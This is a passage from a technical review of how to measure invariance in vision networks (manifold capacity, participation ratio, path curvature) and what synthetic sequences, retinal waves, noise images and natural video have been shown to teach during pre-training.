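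- The radius R is the typical distance (the root mean square) of the anchor points from the manifold's centre, divided by the centre's distance from the origin.
- The dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread out. Formally, it is the average of (t · ŝ)², where t is a random vector that stands for the influence of the other objects and ŝ is the direction from the centre to the anchor point.

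A line segment has dimension 1, and a ball in ten dimensions has dimension 10. The dimension can be larger than the number of ways the object can change. If a single bright pixel moves along a row of four pixels, only its position changes, but the four images are the corners of a tetrahedron, which spans three dimensions.

When D is above about 5, the capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension:

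k = R√D / √(1 + R²)

1/α_c ≈ the integral, from −∞ to k, of (k − t)² φ(t) dt

Here φ is the standard normal density, and k measures how much room the hyperplane must leave around each centre. When k is 0, the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2. When k is large, the capacity is close to 1/k², which equals (1 + 1/R²)/D.

By this formula, a small radius may not be enough. With R = 0.1, the capacity is about 1.2 if D is 10 but only about 0.5 if D is 100. For a high capacity, the radius has to be smaller than about 1/√D.

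The radius can also affect the dimension. Chung and colleagues computed the capacity of ellipsoids with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. When the ellipsoids were small, their dimension was about 14, because the long axes dominated. Once the long radius exceeded about 0.3, the dimension rose towards 200, even though their shape was the same.

As a baseline, Cohen and colleagues derived the radius and dimension of M unrelated points. The radius is √(π − 1), or about 1.46, and the dimension is about 0.73 × M. With 20 views per object, a layer with a radius near 1.46, a dimension near 14.7 and a capacity near 0.1 represents the views of an object as if they were unrelated images.

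### Checking the estimate by simulation

Programs usually estimate capacity from the theory, which assumes infinitely many objects and features and randomly placed, randomly oriented manifolds. Real responses satisfy none of these assumptions exactly. A simulated capacity comes from actually separating the objects:

1. Project the layer's N features onto n random directions.
2. Assign the P objects to two groups at random and test whether a hyperplane separates the groups.
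3. Repeat with new projections and groupings, and record how often separation succeeds.
4. Search for the value n_c at which it succeeds half the time. The simulated capacity is P/n_c.

If 50 objects are separable half the time with 250 projected features, the simulated capacity is 0.2, which is twice the lower bound for 20 views per object. Cohen and colleagues got similar results by picking n of the original features instead of projecting them, except when very few features were active at a time.

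With 50 objects, the simulation needs at least 500 features to measure a capacity of 0.1. The 512 averaged features at the end of a ResNet-18 are just enough. If the early maps are averaged too, the first layers have only 64 features, and the lowest capacity the simulation can measure there is 50/64, or 0.78. The experimenter should therefore keep the positions in the early maps.

Cohen and colleagues found good agreement between simulated and theoretical capacities in networks trained with labels. The simulated values changed little once there were about 50 objects, and radius and dimension changed little above several hundred features. This agreement may not hold in other networks. *Unsupervised learning on spontaneous retinal activity leads to efficient neural representation geometry* (Ligeralde, Kuang and colleagues, 2023), a study of pre-training on retinal waves, reports one apparently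 high capacity for recoloured objects that the simulation did not confirm.

### Correlated centres

Radius and dimension describe each object on its own. Separation also depends on where the objects lie relative to each other. If x_μ is the centre of object μ's manifold, the centre correlation is the average over all pairs of different objects of

|x_μ · x_ν| / (‖x_μ‖ ‖x_ν‖),

which is the size of the cosine between the two centres, ignoring its sign. For centres at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the three values are 0, 0.71 and 0.71, and the centre correlation is 0.47.

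High centre correlation usually lowers capacity, because a random grouping often puts two neighbouring objects on opposite sides, and the hyperplane has to pass through the narrow gap between them. But it can make a particular task easier. If the animals lie in one cluster and the vehicles in another, telling animals from vehicles is easy, even though telling a cat from a dog may be hard.

Units that respond strongly to every image add the same large vector to every centre, which raises the correlation between centres. The shared vector also makes each centre longer, so dividing the radius by that length makes it look small. Cohen and colleagues therefore remove the components that the centres share before they compute radius and dimension.

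### The participation ratio

The participation ratio measures how many dimensions carry the variance of a layer's responses. Its inputs are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the responses' covariance matrix, which are the variances along the perpendicular directions that the matrix picks out:

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

For a layer with four features and eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18, so the ratio is 6²/18 = 2. If all four eigenvalues were equal, the ratio would be 4. If only one were above 0, it would be 1.

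Suppose training raises the last eigenvalue from 0 to 1, so the ratio becomes 49/19, or about 2.6. The new variance may come from a feature that distinguishes cups from bottles, or from random activity unrelated to the objects. The ratio is the same either way, so a rise can't be credited to richer features unless capacity or readout accuracy also improves. Ligeralde and colleagues found that the ratio rose sharply in networks pre-trained on shuffled retinal waves, but accuracy and capacity were low, so they concluded that the networks had learned features irrelevant to the task.

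Experimenters normally compute the participation ratio across all responses, whereas manifold dimension describes the views of one object. A useful layer often has a low manifold dimension and a moderate participation ratio, because the views of each object stay close together while different objects spread out in many directions.

### Capacity across the layers of supervised networks

Cohen and colleagues applied these measures to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained with labels on ImageNet. For most tests, they took 50 classes at a time and treated all the photographs of a class, such as giant pandas, as one manifold. They sampled 4,096 units from each layer.

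Capacity rose along each network, mostly in the last layers. It was close to the value for unrelated points at the pixels and about ten times higher at the end. In AlexNet, for the photographs that most clearly belonged to their class, the dimension fell from above 80 to about 20 between the pixels and the end of the network, and the radius fell from just over 1.4 to 0.8.

Putting these rounded values into the large-k formula shows which change mattered more.

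| Radius | Dimension | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80 | 0.019 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.032 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 0.076 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.128 |

The fall in dimension multiplies the capacity by four, while the fall in radius alone multiplies it by only 1.7. Cohen and colleagues also concluded that dimension contributes more, after replacing the manifolds with balls. Balls with the measured dimension but the radius found at the pixels accounted for about 90% of the capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones.

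Two controls showed that the improvement in capacity came from training. In networks with random weights, capacity rose very little from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues assigned the photographs to classes at random, capacity in the trained network stayed flat across the layers. Centre correlation fell from layer to layer in the trained networks but not in the untrained ones.

To test shifts, they made each manifold from a single photograph of 64 × 64 pixels by moving the object up to 16 pixels. Capacity rose from the pixels to the last layer by a factor that grew with the size of the shifts and reached almost 100. The manifolds' dimension dropped steeply immediately after the pixels, which they expected because convolution can average out much of the variation that shifts cause. Any early drop in a network pre-trained on video should therefore be compared with the drop in an untrained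 copy.

Single operations often improved some measures and worsened others. ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, usually reduced radius and centre correlation but increased dimension. Max-pooling reduced radius and dimension but usually increased centre correlation. Only combinations of operations with trained weights improved all three consistently, so a change in one measure after one operation is weak evidence about separability.

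These 2020 results come from supervised networks. They show that capacity can track how a network builds up object recognition, but they provide no evidence about networks trained on unlabelled video.

### Newer measures: critical dimension and alignment

The main change in the theory since then is that it no longer assumes infinitely many random objects. Chou and colleagues describe the newer framework, GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which works directly with the manifolds an experimenter has recorded. Its central quantity is the critical dimension, N_crit, approximately the number of randomly projected features at which separation succeeds half the time. GLUE defines capacity as P/N_crit, the quantity measured in simulations.

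GLUE also has a formula that avoids repeated simulation. It draws a random direction t in the feature space and finds the nearest vector v that puts every view of every object on its correct side. The critical dimension is the squared distance between t and v, averaged over many draws. For a single invariant object, t is already correct in half the draws, so the distance is 0. In the other half, v differs from t only along the object's direction, and the squared distance averages 1. The overall average is 1/2, so an invariant object needs half a feature and the highest capacity is 2.

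Chou and colleagues compare two classes at a time, with 30 randomly chosen images per class. They average over 200 random directions and repeat the procedure 50 times. Cohen and colleagues' simulated values stabilised only at about 50 objects, so a capacity computed from pairs of classes shouldn't be compared with an older one unless both are recomputed in the same way.

GLUE adds a measure called axis alignment, which is how much the responses to different objects vary in the same directions. Chou and colleagues report that higher alignment lowers capacity, although Cohen and colleagues found that such correlations had only a small effect in their networks. Alignment may also be useful, because if moving any object changes the response in the same direction, one readout can recover position for all objects, as in Niu and colleagues' straightened network, where videos of the same digit followed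 nearly parallel paths.

Capacity can differ between networks that have nearly the same accuracy. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses it to measure how much training changes a network's features. Chou and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on two-layer networks, using five settings that made the features change by different amounts. Test accuracy was nearly identical for all five, but critical dimension ranked them correctly by how much their features changed, throughout training. In their own tests on tasks such as addition modulo 113, the representation improved gradually while test accuracy was still near chance. Pre-training on video might similarly improve a layer before a labelled test shows any gain.

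A newer question is whether these measures predict failures on unfamiliar data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) uses the effective radius and dimension, together with a third GLUE measure called utility, as warning signs, computing all three from responses to familiar data. They could help predict failures on objects at unseen positions, but an experimenter would still need to test those positions directly.

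### How straight a video's path is

Capacity ignores the order of the views. Straightness depends on it, because it describes the path that a layer's responses follow as a video plays. If z(t) is the response to frame t, the change between frames is v(t) = z(t + 1) − z(t), and the curvature is the angle between successive changes:

curvature at t = arccos [ v(t) · v(t + 1) / (‖v(t)‖ ‖v(t + 1)‖) ].

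The curvature of a video is the average of these angles. A straight path has a curvature of 0°. In a layer with many features, the curvature is about 90° if each change is unrelated to the one before it. If the responses to successive frames are unrelated, the curvature is about 120°, because the path moves out to each response and then partly back. The moving bright pixel also has a curvature of 120° in pixel space.

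Low curvature suggests that a layer represents motion predictably, which is closer to equivariance, so curvature doesn't measure invariance. A layer that records an object's position smoothly can have a curvature near 0°, while one that ignores position completely, apart from a little random noise, has a curvature near 120° because only the noise changes.

In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured curvature in many networks and subtracted the curvature of the pixels. The study builds on experiments by Olivier Hénaff and colleagues (2019), who found that natural videos follow straighter paths in human perception than in pixel space.

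Ordinary image classifiers had output paths that were more curved than the paths in the pixels. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most also had straighter paths than the pixels. Among ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened videos more were also more accurate under attack. Networks that were robust in other ways, either doing well on corrupted images or using Zhang's blurring to tolerate shifts, straightened videos less than the attack-resistant ones.

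Harrington and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s on a set of videos with sound. The attack-resistant one had lower curvature, and the probability it gave to the correct label varied less over each video. The comparison covered only two networks, which differed in more than curvature, so it doesn't establish that lower curvature caused the stability. They found that straight outputs were not an advantage for tasks such as outlining objects, where the right answer changes from frame to frame.

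The self-supervised networks in the study, trained on still images with a method called DINO, had about the same curvature as supervised ones, although a DINO vision transformer was somewhat straighter than its supervised counterpart. More recently, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network called CroBo to compress a frame into a single vector and reconstruct a mostly hidden crop of that frame from it (*Pixel-level Scene Understanding in One Token*). On the first 50 frames of the validation videos in DAVIS, a collection of natural videos, the average curvature was 75.4° for CroBo and 103.28° for DINOv2, a newer version of DINO. By the reference values above, successive changes in DINOv2's responses tended to reverse each other, while CroBo's tended to continue in roughly the same direction.

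Each of CroBo's training examples used a single video frame, so its lower curvature can't come from an objective that compares frames over time. The two networks also had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to reconstruction alone. Showing that video pre-training straightens responses requires a control trained on single frames from the same videos. Lee and colleagues report angles without subtracting the pixels' curvature, so their values aren't directly comparable with Harrington and colleagues'.

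### Reading the measures together

The first step is to compare each layer's simulated capacity with 2/M and with the capacity of the same layer in an untrained network. The other measures then help to explain any difference.

| Change relative to the untrained network | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity up, radius and dimension down | The layer brings the views of each object closer together | Whether a readout trained at one position works at others |
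| Capacity up, centre correlation down, radius and dimension unchanged | Objects have moved apart, but the views of each object are no more alike | Similarity between views of the same object |
| Capacity near 2/M, participation ratio well up | The layer has gained features or noise that don't help to identify the objects | Readout accuracy on the same images |
| Participation ratio near 1, centre correlation up | The network has partly or fully collapsed | Whether different objects still get different responses |
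| Radius and dimension down, centre correlation up, capacity unchanged | Crowding of the objects cancels the gain in each one | Capacity after removing the centres' shared components |
| Theoretical capacity up, simulated capacity unchanged | The data violate the theory's assumptions | More objects, or the GLUE estimate |

Only the first pattern is direct evidence of greater invariance, and even that pattern may result from a lower dimension with little change in radius. In that case, the views of an object would still differ, but in fewer directions.

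Each set of values applies to one kind of transformation over one range. Shifts and colour changes need separate manifolds, because mixing them would hide a gain that occurs for only one. The range has to be the same for every network and layer, since a larger shift usually produces a larger manifold. The objects should not come from the pre-training videos, so that a high capacity can't come from familiarity with those objects.

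## What synthetic sequences have been shown to teach

It is hard to check that a natural video contains a given change and no others, because something like a dog crossing a garden changes position, pose, size and lighting all at once. Experimenters write the program that draws an artificial sequence, so they know exactly what changes and can add one change at a time. But circles and blobs look little like photographs, so an invariance learned from them may not carry over to real images.

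### What changes in each signal

The last column gives the invariances that a slowness objective could in principle learn from each signal.

| Signal | Position | Shape | Size | Colour | Possible invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving circles | Changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Shifts |
| Moving, transforming shapes | Changes | Changes | Changes | Fixed | Shifts, rotation, stretching, size |
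| The same shapes with textures | Changes | Changes | Changes | Fixed | The same, for patterned objects |
| Objects moving over noise | Changes | Fixed | Changes | Fixed | Shifts, rotation, size |
| Retinal waves that travel | Changes | Changes | Changes | None | Shifts, changes of outline |
| Retinal waves that swell and shrink | Changes little | Changes | Changes | None | Size, changes of outline |

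The circles and shapes in *Learning Video Representations without Natural Videos* (Yu, Chen and Gandelsman, 2024) move 1.2 to 3 pixels per frame on a 256 × 256 pixel canvas. The transforming shapes also turn by up to 1.8 degrees per frame and grow or shrink by up to 0.5% along each axis. Over 100 frames, one of these shapes can cross the canvas, turn halfway round and become about 65% wider. The objects that move over noise in *SMILE* (Thoker, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) follow a smooth random path, turn by up to 90 degrees either way and vary between half and one and a half times their original size.

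Objects don't change colour in any of these synthetic sequences. Shapes keep their colours throughout, and each pixel of a simulated wave is either on or off. If a network pre-trained on one of these sequences is invariant to colour, the invariance must have another source, such as augmentations. A test of colour invariance needs a video in which objects change colour while in view.

For a network to learn an invariance, the training objective also has to reward ignoring the change. Yu and colleagues and Thoker and colleagues used masked reconstruction, which requires a network to keep track of position. Their gains in accuracy therefore don't imply invariance, even though their videos contain plenty of movement.

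### Adding one property at a time

Yu and colleagues built a series of eight data sets, each changing one aspect of the one before. The first repeats a still frame of overlapping coloured circles to make a film. The circles' radii follow an exponential distribution, so small circles are common and large ones rare, much like objects in natural scenes. In the second, the circles move, passing in front of and behind one another. The next three add triangles and quadrilaterals, then gradual changes of shape, then acceleration. The last three replace the solid colours, first with synthetic textures that imitate the statistics of natural images, then with images from StyleGAN, an image generator used here with untrained weights, and finally with random crops of ImageNet photographs.

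Yu and colleagues pre-trained a vision transformer, ViT-B, with VideoMAE, hiding 75% of the patches, in the same places in every frame. They then trained the network with labels on UCF101, which contains YouTube clips of 101 human actions, or on HMDB51, a similar set with 51. They compared the results with those of a network that started from random weights and one pre-trained with VideoMAE on the UCF101 training clips. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

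| Pre-training data | UCF101, fine-tuned | HMDB51, fine-tuned | UCF101, linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Static circles | 67.8 | 29.2 | 13.2 |
| Moving circles | 85.2 | 52.0 | 15.5 |
| Moving shapes | 86.9 | 56.1 | 20.4 |
| Moving, transforming shapes | 87.7 | 57.6 | 18.8 |
| Accelerating, transforming shapes | 88.1 | 58.9 | 18.9 |
| With synthetic textures | 89.4 | 62.4 | 20.9 |
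| With StyleGAN crops | 90.2 | 64.1 | 25.2 |
| With photograph crops | 91.3 | 64.1 | 24.8 |
| UCF101 videos | 91.3 | 63.0 | 48.0 |

After fine-tuning, the largest gain came from setting the circles in motion, which added 17.4 points on UCF101 and 22.8 on HMDB51. The six later steps together added only 6.1 points on UCF101. Static circles had already added 16.4 points over random weights, so about two fifths of the benefit of pre-training on real video required no change over time.

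The changes to the synthetic videos rank differently under a linear readout. Movement added 2.3 points, less than the 4.9 from mixing in other shapes or the 4.3 from replacing the synthetic textures with StyleGAN images. Gradually changing the shapes lowered accuracy slightly. Pre-training on the best synthetic videos gave about half the accuracy of pre-training on real video. Pre-training on moving circles therefore gave much better starting weights for fine-tuning, but the frozen network's responses still did little to separate the actions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences in low-level properties between their videos and natural images, which fine-tuning can correct.

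VideoMAE's masking may explain the effect of movement. In a static video, the content of a hidden patch never becomes visible, so the network has to predict it from the surrounding patches. A shape moving at 1.2 to 3 pixels per frame crosses a 16-pixel patch in about 5 to 13 frames, so a shape hidden in one frame may be visible in earlier or later frames. The network can fill in the patch by tracking the shape, so training favours representing its position and speed.

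Coherent movement of whole shapes seems to be what makes these synthetic videos useful, since change over time isn't enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues filled the whole frame with StyleGAN textures that drifted randomly from frame to frame, with no moving shapes, fine-tuned accuracy on UCF101 was 68.7%, barely above the 67.8% for static circles. Letting the textures drift inside moving shapes, which is the closest any of these videos comes to changing an object's colours, lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 89.2%.

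How fast the shapes move seems to matter less. Yu and colleagues write that high velocities and accelerations go with better accuracy, but halving the speed gave equal or better results in most of their comparisons. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 84.9% with moving circles and rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points with the other four half-speed data sets. Across 28 data sets, accuracy was more strongly correlated with distance from UCF101 when that distance was measured between individual frames (−0.72) than between whole videos (−0.27). These data sets are variations on the same few designs, so the correlations are only suggestive.

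The steps also differ in how many distinct films the networks saw. For the solid-coloured shapes, the program generated new films throughout pre-training, because the network memorised a small fixed set. For the textured shapes, it used a fixed set of 9,537 films, the same number as in the UCF101 training set. The gain from textures may therefore be somewhat larger than the table suggests.

After fine-tuning on clean clips, the network pre-trained with photograph crops outperformed the one pre-trained on UCF101 for 11 of 14 kinds of video damage, such as noise, blur and camera shake. The network pre-trained with StyleGAN crops did so for only 6. The movement was the same in both cases, so the robustness seems to come from the photographs rather than the movement.

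These results support the claim that pre-training on moving shapes helps on a later task. They don't show whether any layer became invariant to position, because Yu and colleagues measured only accuracy. Any invariance found in the fine-tuned network would also be hard to attribute to the films, because the labelled stage used its own augmentations, including random flips.

### Moving objects on a noise background

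Thoker and colleagues tested whether the benefit survives without natural scenery by pasting moving objects onto a static clip made by repeating a single noise image. Their full method, SMILE, also changes the reconstruction target from pixels to the features of CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with captions. The comparison therefore has two versions, one for each target.

The baseline was VideoMAE pre-trained on about 240,000 natural clips from Kinetics-400, a set of YouTube videos of 400 kinds of action. A ViT-B was pre-trained for 600 epochs (passes through the data), then fine-tuned on three tasks: Kinetics-400, Something-Something V2 (short clips of people handling objects) and FineGym (gymnastics moves). Accuracy is again in per cent.

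| Pre-training data and target | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something | FineGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Objects on noise, pixels | 74.5 | 60.0 | 77.2 |
| Objects on noise, CLIP features | 77.5 | 64.1 | 83.0 |
| Kinetics-400 videos, pixels | 79.0 | 67.0 | 86.6 |

The fair comparison is between the two rows with pixel targets. In those rows, the synthetic clips provided 55% of the benefit of natural video on Kinetics-400, 59% on Something-Something and 74% on FineGym, a gymnastics dataset where many classes differ only in fine details of movement. CLIP features raised all three shares above 80%, but CLIP was trained on a large collection of natural images and captions, so this version adds information that the noise clips don't contain. The pasted objects came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on real pictures, so even the version with pixel targets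 depends indirectly on natural images.

Thoker and colleagues varied the background in a smaller experiment. They pre-trained a smaller transformer to reconstruct pixels and fine-tuned it on a subset of Kinetics-400, where it reached 39.7% without pre-training. Pre-training on clips that repeated one frame of a natural video gave 54.0%, and pasting moving objects onto those frames gave 63.6%. Moving objects gave 59.2% on a black background and 61.9% on noise, so even without a natural scene they taught the network more than still natural scenes did. The 9.6-point gain from pasting moving objects onto natural frames combines the effect of adding objects with the effect of moving them. A control with still objects would separate the two, as Yu and colleagues' static circles do.

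The benefit shrinks when the network already has plenty of natural video. On the full Kinetics-400 set, pasting moving objects onto the videos raised Kinetics-400 accuracy only from 78.3% to 78.9% with pixel targets. *SEVERE++* (2025), a comparison of how well video models generalise, attributes the gains reported elsewhere from artificial movement to the network having to learn from moving objects instead of static backgrounds. In *The TIME Machine* (2026), a model of motion trained purely on simulations worked on real videos without further training.

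Thoker and colleagues also compared networks' responses to different frames of the same Kinetics video. SMILE's network, pre-trained on natural video with pasted objects, varied more in its responses between frames than networks trained with other methods. They interpret this as better awareness of time. A slowness objective would produce the opposite, so the movement of the pasted objects appears to have made the network more sensitive to change in this case.

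### Predicting natural film after retinal waves

Simulated retinal waves are a simpler signal than pasted objects. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, argued that the visual system could learn from spontaneous activity, such as retinal waves, in much the same way as it later learns from sight. May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2025), in *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, tested whether waves prepare a network for motion by training networks to predict the next frame of a film.

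May and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers and recurrent connections, which carry information from one frame to the next. It received ten frames of 64 × 64 pixels and had to predict the eleventh, with the mean squared error of the pixels as its score. The films included a simulation of what a mouse would see while running down a corridor with patterned walls, and a much more complex recording from a camera on a cat's head. They compared networks pre-trained on waves that travelled in a preferred direction, networks pre-trained on waves that expanded and contracted, networks with no pre-training, and networks whose weights they shuffled within each layer after pre-training on travelling waves.

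Pre-training on either kind of wave lowered the network's error on the corridor film before it had seen any of that film, and the network then learned the film faster. Shuffling the weights removed the advantage, so it came from the arrangement of the weights, not their overall distribution. Networks pre-trained on travelling waves also learned the cat footage faster. Once all the networks had trained until they began to overfit, their errors on the corridor film were about the same.

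Because pre-training adds training time, May and colleagues ran a second comparison in which they replaced the first one, two or four epochs of corridor film with the same number of epochs of waves. They also cut the wave data to 500 sequences per epoch, the size of the corridor set, so that networks at the same point had seen equal numbers of sequences. The pre-trained networks still reached a lower error early in training, despite having seen less corridor film, but the others caught up again. The matched comparison covered the corridor film and two simple films of changing circles, but for the cat footage the waves were extra training. TUM's press release *How artificial intelligence can learn from mice* (2025) mentions the advantage but not that it disappears.

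Several controls suggest that the networks learned something general about moving patterns. Pre-training on squares that moved two pixels per frame worked about as well as pre-training on travelling waves, blurred waves worked slightly better, and the waves' preferred direction made little difference. Pre-training also made the network depend more on recent frames. With waves, the most recent input frame's influence on the output unit under study rose by 40% over an untrained network, close to the 37% increase from full training on the corridor. A network could learn from any of these films that the next frame looks mostly like the last one.

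The films of changing circles also support this explanation. In one, a circle steadily brightened or darkened. Networks pre-trained on waves learned to predict this film faster, although the waves consisted only of black and white pixels and never changed gradually in brightness. Therefore, if pre-training helps a network with one kind of change, that does not prove the pre-training sequence taught that change.

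Faster learning does not indicate invariance either. Predicting the next frame's pixels requires information about position, as reconstruction does. May and colleagues measured prediction error, the units' sensitivity to each input frame and their responses to striped patterns, but not whether the units' responses stayed the same when an object moved.

### Waves and noise as still images

Simulated retinal waves can also help when the order of their frames plays no part. *ReWaRD* (Cappell, Stoll and colleagues, 2023) used supervised pre-training, in which a ResNet-50 learned to classify single frames by the simulator settings that produced them. These settings control properties such as the speed, size and duration of a wave, and each combination was a class. Five settings with four values each gave 4⁵ = 1,024 classes, and a sixth gave 4,096. The labels gave the network some reason to ignore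 how far a wave had travelled, because frames from different moments of the same wave shared a label. Random rotations and reflections of the images gave it a reason to ignore those changes too.

A network pre-trained on 4,096 classes of waves and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 60.3% for a network trained from scratch. Pre-training on artificial fractals gave 71.2%, so the benefit wasn't specific to waves. On ImageNet, pre-training on waves raised accuracy from 68.2% to 71.0% when the starting learning rate was 0.01. At a rate of 0.1, the network trained from scratch reached 72.4% and the wave-trained network 71.8%. The apparent benefit on ImageNet therefore came from a learning rate that was too low for training from scratch. The CIFAR-100 comparison also used the lower rate, so part of that gain may have the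 same cause. Cappell and colleagues found that the first layer's filters resembled the edge detectors of the visual cortex, but they didn't test whether any layer tolerated shifts.

In *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021) pre-trained a ResNet-50 with MoCo v2 on 1.3 million still noise images from each of several random generators. The images had no time dimension, so any invariance to shifts or colour came from MoCo's augmentations. They evaluated the network by training linear readouts on 100 ImageNet classes.

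| Pre-training images | Accuracy of linear readout |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10.8% |
| Overlapping shapes in solid colours | 38.3% |
| Noise with the statistics of natural images | 56.0% |
| Images from an untrained StyleGAN | 58.7% |
| Four kinds of generated image together | 60.7% |
| Photographs of places | 76.0% |
| ImageNet photographs | 86.1% |

The overlapping shapes come from the same family of images as Yu and colleagues' static circles. Even without movement, they more than tripled the accuracy of random weights. A film of moving shapes should always have a matched control made of its individual frames, because a model can learn a good deal from the frames alone. Baradad and colleagues found that the best generators produced images that were varied and structurally similar to natural images, though not necessarily realistic. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) continues this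 work by relating the quality of pre-training to how energy is distributed in the noise.

### Measuring invariance directly

Dähne, Wilbert and Wiskott (2014) examined the learned responses in *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells*, whereas Baradad, Yu, Thoker, Cappell and their colleagues judged their networks by accuracy on later tasks. They applied slow feature analysis, which favours steady responses, to 3,600 frames of simulated waves covering 15 minutes of activity in a grid of 128 × 128 retinal cells. To get more training data, they cut the grid into 289 overlapping patches of 16 × 16 pixels and joined the patches' films end to end, with blank frames between them.

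Each learned unit computes a quadratic function of its patch, equivalent to a weighted sum of squared filter responses plus a linear term. Such a function can keep the same value when a pattern shifts slightly. Suppose two filters prefer the same stripes a quarter of a cycle apart, so that their responses to stripes at phase φ (position within the cycle) are cos φ and sin φ. Each response changes as the stripes move, but the sum of their squares, cos²φ + sin²φ, is always 1. Training for slowness favours such a combination if patterns in the training film keep moving across the patch.

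Dähne and colleagues tested the 50 slowest units with striped patterns of different orientations, widths and phases. They measured each unit's sensitivity to phase by the ratio F1/F0, where F0 is the average response over all phases and F1 is the amplitude of the part that rises and falls once per phase cycle. If the response is F0 + F1 cos φ, a ratio of 0 means complete invariance to phase. Forty-five of the 50 units had a ratio below 1, the criterion physiologists use to identify complex cells, which are cells in the visual cortex that tolerate small shifts. Most units were still selective, responding strongly to some orientations and weakly to others.

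The threshold of 1 for classing a unit as a complex cell is generous. A unit with an average response of 1 and a ratio of 0.9 would still vary between 0.1 and 1.9 as the stripes moved, so it would not be invariant. Plots of the units' responses are stronger evidence, because they show that most units varied more with orientation than with phase. The shifts were also small. Two cycles of stripes spanned a 16-pixel patch, so the largest possible displacement was half a cycle, or 4 pixels. Tolerance to such small shifts is found in early visual layers and doesn't show that a whole network could recognise an object across a large canvas.

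Ligeralde and colleagues tested a deep network pre-trained on retinal waves for tolerance to larger shifts. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trains networks without convolution on simulated waves. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) uses nine-frame films of handwritten digits moving over a black canvas at random speeds. After pre-training, one linear readout on the frozen network predicts the digit and another predicts its velocity. A network that keeps the digit but ignores motion would predict the digit well and its velocity badly. A third readout for position would show whether the network had also discarded where the digit was, which the velocity readout can't show.

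## What natural video has been shown to teach

Most methods that pre-train on natural video also crop and recolour the frames, so a network's invariance to position or colour may come from these augmentations rather than from changes between frames over time.

Cropping usually has more influence on position invariance than motion in the video does. If two square crops each keep 40% of a frame's area, their sides are 63% as long as the frame's. Once the crops are enlarged to full size, an object that stays in the middle of the scene can appear 21% of the way across one and 79% of the way across the other. Few objects move that far in a second. The difference is greater for colour, because a cup on a table keeps its colour from one second to the next, while the augmentations change it in most pairs.

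| The two images in a positive pair | Possible source of shift invariance | Possible source of colour invariance |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, cropped and recoloured twice | Augmentations | Augmentations |
| Two frames, cropped and recoloured | Augmentations or video | Augmentations or video |
| Two frames, cropped only | Augmentations or video | Video |
| Two frames, unaltered | Video | Video |

Comparing the top two rows shows what time adds to the augmentations. Showing that video teaches an invariance by itself requires one of the bottom two rows. The three studies of frame pairs described next include neither, because two frames a second apart have nearly the same colours. Without colour changes, a network could match the frames by their overall tint and learn little about the objects. It would probably also become more sensitive to colour.

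### Pairs of frames against single frames

Purushwalkam and Gupta turned to video because of a weakness they found in networks trained on photographs. On their firing score, described earlier, the contrastive method MoCo v2 did better than a supervised network on partly hidden objects (occlusion) but worse on changes of viewpoint, changes of light direction (90.3 against 94.6) and different members of one category (62.5 against 66.1). Random crops don't help with viewpoint, because every crop of a photograph shows the object from the same angle.

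Crops can also do harm, because two crops of a living room may show a couch and a dining table, and the loss then trains the network to respond to them similarly. Purushwalkam and Gupta argued that contrastive methods avoid this problem on ImageNet because most of its photographs show one central object. To test the idea, they trained MoCo v2 on 118,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MSCOCO, and again on 118,000 single objects cut out of those scenes. A linear classifier for isolated objects reached a mean average precision of 71.9 out of 100 on the first network and 75.3 on the second.

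The video experiment compared several ways of training a ResNet-50 on 118,000 frames from TrackingNet, a collection of about 30,000 clips made for object tracking. The baseline treated every frame as a separate photograph. Another network paired each frame with one at least 40 frames away in the same clip. A third also learned from pairs of regions, which an algorithm found without labels and followed from frame to frame by comparing the baseline network's features. All the networks used MoCo v2's usual crops and colour changes.

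| Positive pairs | Viewpoint score | Occlusion score | Light direction score | Isolated objects | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame, augmented twice | 81.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 | 70.9 | 30.3% |
| Two frames | 83.9 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 72.2 | 29.3% |
| Two frames and tracked regions | 85.0 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 75.9 | 36.5% |

Pairing whole frames raised the scores for viewpoint and light direction by 2.3 points each. Both properties change within a clip, so a slowness objective should produce these gains. Pairing whole frames also lowered the occlusion score by 1.8 points and ImageNet accuracy by 1 point. These differences are small, and Purushwalkam and Gupta do not report how much the scores vary across repeated runs.

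Tracked regions helped much more, but they add object-sized crops as well as changes over time. The MSCOCO experiment had already shown that such crops help without video. The study has no control that pairs each region with itself in the same frame, which would separate the two effects.

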